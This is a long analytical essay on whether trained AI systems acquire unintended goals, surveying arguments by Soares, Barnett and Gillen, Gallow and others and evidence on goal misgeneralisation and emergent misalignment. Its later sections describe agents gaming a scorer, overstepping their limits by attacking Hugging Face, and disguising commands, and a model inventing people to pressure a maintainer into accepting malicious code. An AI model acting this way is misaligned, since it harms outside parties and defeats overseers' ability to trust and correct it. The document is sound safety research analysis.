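Giving a supervised model more autonomy is dangerous if the model would then use its ability for something that neither its developers nor its users want. The redirection claim says that a system with general ability would do this if it had such a goal, so the claim matters only if training can produce one. The whole line of reasoning goes like this:

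1. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour. They don't write a goal into it directly.
2. Different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
3. So a system can do well in training and come out with an unintended goal.
4. Hard tasks call for a system that keeps steering towards some outcome, but it need not be the outcome that developers rewarded.
5. The system's skills keep working in new situations, because the world exposes mistakes about how it works. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal.
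6. So the system pursues the unintended goal with all its skill, and people who try to stop it become obstacles.

The case for the first three steps comes mostly from Barnett and Gillen, and the rest from two essays by Soares.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Developers usually train a model by running it, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Barnett and Gillen call this behavioural training. The score depends only on behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score in training.

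Suppose an AI writes reports for a manager, and three facts matter about each report: whether it is accurate, whether it is on time and whether it pleases the manager. That makes eight possible outcomes. If accurate reports always please the manager during training and inaccurate ones never do, only four of the eight occur. A goal could count each of the other four as good or bad, so $2^4=16$ possible goals would get the same score in training. One of them is to please the manager on time, whether or not the report is accurate. That goal makes no difference to the AI's behavior until an inaccurate report would please the manager.

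Barnett and Gillen give several examples in which good behaviour hides something that developers didn't want.

| What developers reward | What the system may learn | When the difference appears |
|---|---|---|
| Solving puzzles without hacking the program that checks answers | A false belief that hacking doesn't work | It finds out that hacking works |
| Making money legally | A goal of making money, with a filter that blocks obvious theft | It can pay someone else to steal |
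| Running a factory well | Some desire for power over people, because influence over employees helped | It gets a chance at much more power |
| Solving the puzzle in a written description | A habit of adopting any goal that looks like a puzzle description | It reads similar text in an ordinary document |

A system that understands its training might also behave well on purpose, to stop developers from changing its goal. Any one of these problems is enough to produce an unintended goal, so Barnett and Gillen think developers who use current methods are unlikely to avoid them all. They don't claim that it is impossible. They also think a system whose goals shifted a lot during a long task would most likely break and so pose little threat.

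However, the 16 goals in the example aren't necessarily equally likely just because they all fit the training. A network can learn to multiply numbers it has never seen, even though countless other rules give the same answers on every sum in its training set and different answers elsewhere. Training favours some rules over others, and it may favour some goals too. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the other possible desires. Barnett and Gillen partly agree, since they expect developers to have more success with goals that the training method happens to favour. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that training gets goals wrong more often than skills.

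### Evolution and birth control

Soares offers an example from evolution in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and aliens who watched early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to do this. But people wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and in those days getting these things tended to lead to more descendants. When people later invented birth control, it became clear that they had never been aiming to spread their genes. Greater understanding had given them new ways to get what they already wanted, without making them care about their genes.

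Soares expects something similar in AI. A system that succeeds at long tasks has to pursue some outcome, but he thinks that outcome will probably be "a tangled web of correlates" of what developers intended.

The example is useful as a real case of broad ability serving goals that differ from what training, in a loose sense, had rewarded. But developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. Soares accepts that people can foresee the problem and adjust the training. Early humans also had no concept of genes, so selection could hardly have made them want to spread theirs. A language model learns a great deal from its training text about what people want, so it can at least represent the intended goal.

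This does not reassure Soares. A model can learn to answer moral questions correctly without being motivated by the answers, much as people who understand evolution still eat because they enjoy food. He is right that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, but this makes his view hard to test. He admits that he has already seen most of the evidence he expects to get in advance, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

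### Why skills might carry over when goals don't

Soares's other essay describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's skills start to work far outside the situations it trained in. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape and answers moral dilemmas well. The company concludes that making the AI safe was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master subjects such as biotechnology. What it learned about thinking accurately still works, but its training to accept shutdown doesn't, because shutdown would interfere with almost anything it might be trying to do.

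His explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to understand the world and get things done, so systems can learn to think well from many starting points. These lessons are equally useful whatever the system's goal is, so the goal is a "free parameter".

This is also why a badly designed task can still teach real skill. Suppose a company trains an AI to plan deliveries and rewards it for high customer ratings. The training map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, and customers give higher ratings when the AI blames delays on the weather, even if the weather was fine. The AI learns to plan routes, but it also learns to rely on the bridge and to make false excuses. Once it is in use, a van reaches the river and can't cross, so the AI has a reason to correct its map. But the excuses keep working, so even if the AI notices that they are false, it has no reason to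 stop making them unless it already cares about honesty.

The difference between skills and goals is plausible, but less sharp than this example suggests. The world corrects only the mistakes that get in a system's way, and some false beliefs never do. People can also correct a system's goals, since customers complain and developers retrain it. That works as long as people notice the problem and the system doesn't stop them from fixing it. Soares says he is summarising his position rather than arguing for it, and that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

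### Planning on request

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares overstates the connection between doing long tasks and wanting things. A system that is very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" finds ways round obstacles to X, so it meets Soares's definition of wanting X. But if somebody asks about Y instead, it may plan for Y just as well. People can control what such a system "wants" by changing the request. The argument for catastrophe depends on goals that people can't control or test for, and Christiano thinks Soares's definition of wanting doesn't establish that systems will have any.

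Christiano expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly comes with it. He expects this tendency to grow with competence in general, not just with the ability to do long tasks. If so, a system trained only on many short tasks could still end up with an unintended goal.

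Other commenters pointed out that in the language-model agents of the time, people had designed the parts that kept the agent on course. The model did one step at a time, like an employee who thinks only about today's work while a manager handles the long-term plan. Developers could also train a system for a six-month project by having a person rate an hour of its work at a time. The system might then pursue the rater's approval, but it would have less reason to pursue any particular result six months later. The commenters admitted that this method might make the system less capable, and that their argument would no longer apply if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning instead of imitating people or following a human-designed procedure.

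One of Soares's defenders answered that a system which wants whatever people ask it to want still wants something. On this view, the essay only had to show that systems which succeed at long tasks want things, and whether people can control those wants is a separate question. This reading is reasonable, but it means that any reason to expect an unintended goal has to come from the argument about training, not the argument about long tasks.

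Soares also argued that requesting a plan can't replace a system that responds to results as they come in. A commenter asked why people couldn't request the best next action each time. They could, and this would keep a person or a scaffold in charge of the goal. But someone would still have to trust the answers, because a system with its own goal could give advice that served that goal.

### Three ways out

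Steven Byrnes, who appears to have written the review posted under Soares's essay, describes three ways to avoid the danger, at least in principle:

- A system can want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, as people can. If the desire for integrity is strong enough, it wins when the two conflict.
- Developers can try to build a system whose desire to finish the project doesn't make betraying people look attractive in new situations. One idea is to reward the way the system works instead of the results it gets. The reviewer thinks the idea is sound but doubts how practical it is.
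- Developers can choose not to build systems that carry out long projects by themselves.

Barnett and Gillen accept that a powerful AI could have competing commitments and need not pursue its goals "by any means necessary". They worry that training may produce only shallow constraints. For example, a rule against false statements doesn't stop a system from misleading people with selected true ones. A constraint can also be separate from what the system is trying to achieve, like a fear of heights that a person works to overcome when it gets in the way.

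A more capable system can consider more plans, so it is more likely to find one that gets around a flawed constraint. Suppose that one plan in a thousand misleads people without breaking a rule meant to prevent this, and works better than any honest plan. A system that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 10,000 is almost certain to. A system that cared about not misleading people would reject the plan, so the problem is how to train that concern rather than the rule. Barnett and Gillen suggest defining honesty by its outcome, such as whether people would be upset if they knew what the system knew. But developers would face the same difficulties in instilling this goal as any other.

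Barnett and Gillen also doubt that a goal can be limited to certain situations. Research leads to possibilities unlike any in training, and a system couldn't do the research if its goal didn't help it recognise which of them are good. This shows that the goal must apply to new scientific problems, but not that it must apply to plans against the system's supervisors. A chemist can do inventive research for decades without ever considering whether to blackmail the safety inspector. Nobody has shown that training can reliably produce a similar limit in AI, though the argument doesn't rule it out.

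The third option would work if developers chose it, although the cost of keeping people in charge of long projects is a reason to expect that they won't.

### Would a general system correct its own goals?

General ability might make an unintended goal less dangerous. A system that understands law, medicine and politics may also understand ethics, and it might give up a bad goal after thinking about it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) use this possibility to object to the standard argument for extinction risk. They take that argument to have two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

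Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and decide what matters. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to achieve a given goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who fear AI imagine that it might rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances of winning. The program would have to look beyond the game to think of these plans. Müller and Cannon ask why it then couldn't realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. A foot soldier only has to find good ways to follow orders, but a general may decide that a battle isn't worth winning.

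Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent system could reflect on its goal, but it would use that same goal as the standard for judging it. A system whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would check whether switching to protecting ecosystems would lead to more paperclips. Usually it would not. Häggström allows for unusual exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that promises a huge number of paperclips if the system changes its goal and threatens to destroy paperclips if it refuses. Changing the goal would then be the best way to get paperclips.

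This is a good answer to the charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system can look beyond a game for new ways to win and still judge everything it finds by whether it helps to win. But the answer works best for a system with a single, clear goal. When a biologist asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more, he replied that an AI which changed its goal for that reason would never really have been a paperclip maximiser. His reply is true by definition, so it is no evidence about whether developers will ever build one.

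Barnett and Gillen expect trained systems to be messier, with false beliefs, habits they can overcome and goals that may shift. Such a system might well change its goals after thinking about them, but they see no particular reason why the changes would bring the goals closer to what people intended. Häggström leaves some questions about moral realism unsettled. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, and understanding them is enough to motivate a system, Müller and Cannon's objection becomes stronger.

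Müller and Cannon think a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they say that they may have overlooked a sound argument for extinction risk. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, argues that people use the orthogonality thesis as if it showed that hostile AI is likely, when it shows only that hostile AI is possible. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the thesis alone, because showing that bad goals are likely requires evidence about how training produces goals.

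### What if goals were random?

Instrumental convergence might let us predict some of a system's behaviour even if nobody knows what goal it will have. Gallow tests this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He assumes that every way the world could turn out has the same expected value for Sia, that higher and lower values are equally likely, and that knowing how much Sia values one world doesn't help predict how much it values another.

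On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. When it has three or more options, some can be more likely than others to rank highest. Gallow finds three such biases. The examples below also assume that Sia's values for all worlds come from the same bell curve.

The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Sia's expected value for an action is an average over the worlds $w$ that the action might lead to, and an average of many independent values tends to be less extreme than a single one. The spread of this expected value is proportional to

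$$\sqrt{\sum_w P(w)^2},$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that the action leads to world $w$. An action with one certain result has a spread of 1, and an action with four equally likely results has a spread of 0.5. If Sia must choose between one action of the certain kind and two of the uncertain kind, it picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. A larger spread makes an action more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

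Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or change them and certainly end up with A. Keeping them gives Sia the better of two possible worlds, while changing them gives it only one, so it keeps them two times out of three.

For a similar reason, Sia tends to choose actions that lead to more choices later. If it sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, it passes up the first prize nine times out of ten. But this tendency can also lead Sia to risk its survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it lives. Its preference for more choices makes it more likely to play Russian roulette.

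Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent. He also points out that something can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. He concludes that an argument from random desires gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

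Gallow's result about pairs of actions may make convergence look weaker than it is. Sia could be equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, one that starts with gathering resources and one that doesn't. But if many more plans start with gathering resources, the best plan will probably be one of them. Gallow accepts that their greater number creates a bias in their favour, but says such plans may also leave more to chance, which creates a bias against them. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a given case. The assumption that values are independent is also unrealistic. A system that likes a world with a billion paperclips will probably like a world with a billion and one. Gallow responds to such objections by asking what distribution of desires his critics would use instead.

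Other philosophers question instrumental convergence more directly. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow, however, considers goal preservation the most plausible of the usual convergent aims. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two existing kinds of account supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

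Developers don't choose goals at random, so we can't predict how a trained system will behave from the biases Gallow describes or from the objections to them. Gallow agrees that predicting this requires research into what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

### What breadth adds

Even a narrow system can acquire an unintended goal. Barnett and Gillen imagine training a chess program to win while keeping its bishops as far apart as possible. The program might learn to win, but follow the bishop rule only in its quick judgements about which moves to consider. A deeper search could then override the rule. The developers would not have got the goal they wanted, but the only harm would be some unwanted chess moves.

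A general system would have more ways to pursue an unintended goal than a specialised one. A specialised trading program that had learned only to make money might manipulate prices, which could do serious damage, but it couldn't hire a thief. A general system could find one, write a persuasive message and arrange the payment, using skills it had learned for legitimate work. Barnett and Gillen make a similar point about research. A scientist has to work out how complicated systems behave from limited, indirect evidence, and the same skill would help an AI find weaknesses in the measures meant to contain it.

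Soares's prediction about shutdown also depends on breadth. He says that to a system that excels at removing obstacles, a person trying to shut it down is "just another wrench" in its plans. Stockfish can't act on anything outside chess, but a general system may know where the power switch is, who controls it and how to persuade them to leave it alone. Whether it would resist shutdown depends on its goals, including any commitment to let people stop it.

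Breadth can also affect whether the system has the right goal. A system that learns new skills during a project will meet more situations that its training didn't cover, and each could reveal a difference between its goal and the intended one. But a system that understands people well can often tell what someone meant by a vague instruction, whereas a specialised program would follow a badly written rule literally. That prevents harm from misunderstandings, but it doesn't help if the system understands the instruction and has a different goal.

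## Have AI systems turned general ability to unintended goals?

An AI system can do something its users never wanted without having a different goal from theirs. Before a case of misbehaviour counts as evidence for the redirection claim, we need to know what the system was trying to achieve. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a fault in a program, and judges the result with automatic tests. The agent could go wrong in three ways:

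- It could use unintended means, such as a colleague's password, to make a genuine repair.
- It could pursue a training proxy, meaning something that went along with reward in training. If passing the tests earned reward, the agent might rewrite the tests so that they pass and leave the fault alone.
- It could pursue an unrelated goal, for example by fixing the fault and also copying customers' data for a purpose that has nothing to do with the job.

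Training proxies and unrelated goals are both unintended goals, so they are directly relevant to the redirection claim. An agent that uses unintended means is still working on the goal people gave it, so those cases are not directly relevant to the claim. They still matter for the larger argument, because an agent that will deceive people to finish an assigned task might also deceive them to pursue a goal of its own.

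### Agents that learned a proxy

The first clear demonstrations came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a game called CoinRun, in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still avoid the enemies but used that skill to pursue a proxy, the end of the level, instead of the coin.

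Success rates can hide the fact that an agent has learned an unintended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved, but a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time because the coin is often in the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, not that it had partly learned the right goal.

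Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that separates a wrong goal from mere incompetence. They say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system earns little reward in a new situation and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the path the system took, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability that a system pursuing some reward would take that path, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability that a system without a goal would. Suppose a robot in a corridor takes ten steps, all to the right. A robot that steps at random would do this in about 0.1% of runs. A robot that is heading for the right-hand end, and steps toward it 90% of the time, would do it in about 35% of runs. If the robot is equally likely to be heading for either end, that falls to about 17%, which is still far above the random robot's 0.1%.

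Whether a goal best explains the robot's path depends on which goalless systems one considers. If half of them step right every time, then always stepping right explains the path better than any goal does. CoinRun is more convincing evidence of a goal than the corridor because its levels vary, so an agent that always did the same thing would soon die.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind report more cases and stress that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers' feedback is entirely correct. The table gives examples from both groups.

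| Game | What earned reward | What changed after training | What the agent then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | The coin moved away from the right-hand end | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze | Reaching the cheese | The cheese moved out of the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Keys became more common than chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |
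| Apples and monsters | Eating apples and avoiding monsters | Games lasted long enough for the monsters to die out | Kept collecting shields it no longer needed |
| Coloured spheres | Visiting the spheres in the right order | Its guide began to visit them in the wrong order | Followed the guide and lost more and more points |

The spheres experiment shows why a wrong goal can be worse than a loss of skill. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing sensible, which would usually score about zero. When it could see normally but had a bad guide, it got round every obstacle and ended with a large negative score. It could see the penalties as it received them, so it had the information it needed to stop.

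In another of their games, an agent's growing skill created a situation it couldn't handle. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that chopping more was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could die out, it wiped them out and never had the chance to learn this.

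More varied training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, and the agent in the monster game behaved well once it had trained on longer games. The maze agent needed more variation. It kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was only somewhere near it, and relied on the cheese itself only after the researchers had spread it over quite a large area. In all these games, the researchers already knew which proxy to separate from the goal. Developers of a general system would have to guess which of its many possible proxies matter.

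The experiments are good evidence that a system can keep its skills while pursuing an unintended goal. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers mostly chose games in which a proxy and the real goal coincided during training. The spheres experiment is an exception, since another team had built that agent for a different purpose. Most of the agents were also specialised, so a system doesn't need general ability to use its skills for an unintended goal.

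One of DeepMind's examples did involve a general language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Shah and colleagues showed it ten worked examples in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknown letters in a sum and then works out the answer. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, but the mistake is so small that calling the habit a goal adds little.

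### Training on bad code

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a more alarming result with language models in their 2025 paper *Emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on code with security holes. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because it went far beyond what the training examples contained. Similar training on secure code had no such effect.

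Of the three kinds of misbehaviour, this comes closest to an unrelated goal, since nobody had rewarded the model for aiming to harm people. But the measurements mostly cover models' answers, and a violent answer doesn't show that a model would keep working towards violence when something got in its way.

How often the effect appears depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the widely quoted 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions chosen in advance.

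Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a larger test, in which they trained versions of GPT-4o and 12 downloadable models on either insecure or secure code. Each version completed 240 sentences, including one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the other 12 models showed it in both of two training runs.

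Both of those models have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. If larger models have more general ability, then more general models may be easier to corrupt. But the evidence for a threshold at 200 billion is weak, because only three of the 12 models are larger than that, and one of the three showed the effect in only one run.

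The effect may also be avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that most had nearly learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports less encouraging results. In most of its tests, misalignment grew as a model's errors on its training examples fell, and changing the pace of training didn't produce a model that had learned the examples equally well but was much less misaligned. The two results may be compatible, because a model can become competent at writing insecure code well before it stops getting better at imitating the training examples. A developer who only wants that competence may be able to stop training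 at that point and avoid some of the misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers produced some. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from further training of any kind, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. This is why *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful training dataset with a matching harmless one, and separates new misbehaviour from a general loss of ability.

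### Is emergent misalignment robust?

In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argued in *An Emergent Mirage* that the phenomenon is brittle. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, safe advice seemed remarkably effective, because about 40 examples were enough to make the model behave well, and it stayed well behaved when training on risky advice resumed.

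The cure depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice caused misalignment again. They conclude that both the misalignment and its reversal are sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that an internal change that earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment didn't reliably coincide with it.

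The paper's title overstates its findings. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment and say their results don't mean it is absent. The experiment mainly undermined the evidence that a little safe training permanently protects a model. They also used only one model and concentrated on one subject.

Other researchers continue to find large effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. Each figure comes from 1,344 answers to 168 questions, many more than the original eight questions.

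The best clue to how this happens comes from the models' internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of patterns in that activity associated with a certain kind of persona. When the researchers blocked these patterns throughout the harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the patterns to a model that had received no harmful training made it misaligned.

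If this is right, training a model on bad advice brings out a kind of character it already knew how to imitate, rather than teaching it new goals. A chess program could hardly be corrupted this way, because it has never learned to imitate anyone. Broad training may therefore create a risk that narrow training doesn't, apart from any extra skill it gives the model. But a model that plays a villain in its answers might not keep doing so through a long project, and these experiments don't test whether it would.

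### Consistent mistakes and random ones

The argument for catastrophe needs systems that pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail like that, or whether they are a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the total error into two parts:

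$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 12 and 16 has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 0.2.

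Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions, repairs to real software and questions about safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although they were right about as often.

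The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about the same or less coherent, and that last trend was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards a mathematical function's lowest point. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

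Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their conclusion challenges MIRI's picture of systems that keep pursuing a target despite obstacles. It also fits common experience with language models, which often fail at a task and then succeed on another attempt.

However, rising incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that failures are becoming more random in absolute terms. If a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50 fall to 2 and 8, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though variance has fallen by more than four-fifths. Averaging can also reverse the trend. If one averages four independent answers from the model that alternates between 12 and 16, the variance falls from 4 to 1 and incoherence drops to about 0.06. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging reduces variance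 in this way. They doubt that it would help much with actions in the world, because a system usually can't go back and try again. But a system can often check its work before it acts, and they expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect.

A larger difficulty with using the result to judge the redirection claim is that consistent error does not always mean a wrong goal. A model that always gives the wrong capital of Australia may simply have a false belief. The measure can also miss wrong goals. In the software test, success means passing automatic checks, so an agent that tampered with the checks would appear to have made no error. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what earned reward and what people wanted. They worry that where there is a mismatch, consistent pursuit of the wrong thing would come to dominate as models improve.

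### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent received a piece of software and a known weakness in it, and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages for others. A few days later, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

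OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days investigating at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to the same report.

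The agents' reasons make more sense in the order in which events occurred:

1. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, because the weakness in question couldn't be used in the way the task required. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat mostly had tasks like this.
2. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right data without doing the task.
3. They believed, wrongly, that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records of what they had done.
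4. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. METR thinks that stealing answers was a less important motive.

These agents kept trying to get a passing score even after they were confident that the task was impossible. An agent that cared about the task would have had little reason to continue and could have reported the problem instead. The agents' behaviour therefore fits the pursuit of a training proxy, with the attack as a means to it, better than it fits the pursuit of the assigned goal by unintended means. They went ahead with the attack even though they could tell that it was outside their task and unethical.

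Agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, in order to gather information for the others, which would be hard to explain if each agent had wanted only its own score. Some of the volunteers had little left to lose, since they thought the scorer would disqualify them or had nearly used up their allotted resources. But METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, which nobody had asked for. This might be a proxy too, if helpfulness earned reward in training, or it might be closer to an unrelated goal.

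The label "training proxy" is provisional because we know that the agents sought a score, but not that training on scores made them do so. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs.

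The investigators inferred the agents' motives from about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. There was far too much text to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records, agents had successfully disguised one command as another, though all the cases the investigators saw were small tests. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and were instead trying to deceive the scorer, which would have misled people as a side effect.

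The attack does not clearly refute *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards a common purpose, but they were not always coherent. They came into conflict with one another and never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for. Their cheated answers would have passed from the start, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade.

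The attack is also weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in this test, but METR's analysis covers only those that used the message board. Of the 533 that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. That is not the rate for agents in general. The agents could read one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent, and a few early agents may have drawn in most of the rest.

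### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month, something similar happened while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running seven models through a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet to download tools, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

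In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

AISI says the agent did these things to complete its assigned task, which makes this a case of unintended means. The distinction from the Hugging Face attack is less firm than it sounds, because completing the task and getting a good result were the same thing in AISI's challenge. OpenAI's impossible tasks accidentally separated the two, but in AISI's challenge an agent pursuing only a good result would have behaved the same way as one pursuing the task.

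Some of AISI's choices made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also hadn't told the agent not to deceive people, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. But in other runs, an agent took unsanctioned action even though it had everything it needed to succeed as intended. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, rather than thinking everything was part of the test.

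| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't measure each model's tendency to misbehave. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent and the models all had the same rate of unsanctioned action, that rate could be as high as about 7%.

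Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another independent tester besides AISI disclosed similar behaviour on the same day, and that some of the attempts to break into other organisations' systems succeeded. All these events occurred during tests of the models' ability to hack, a setting about as favourable to hacking as any. They show that such behaviour is possible outside a simulation, but they are weak evidence about what the same models do when somebody asks them to plan a holiday or check a contract.

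### Willingness and skill

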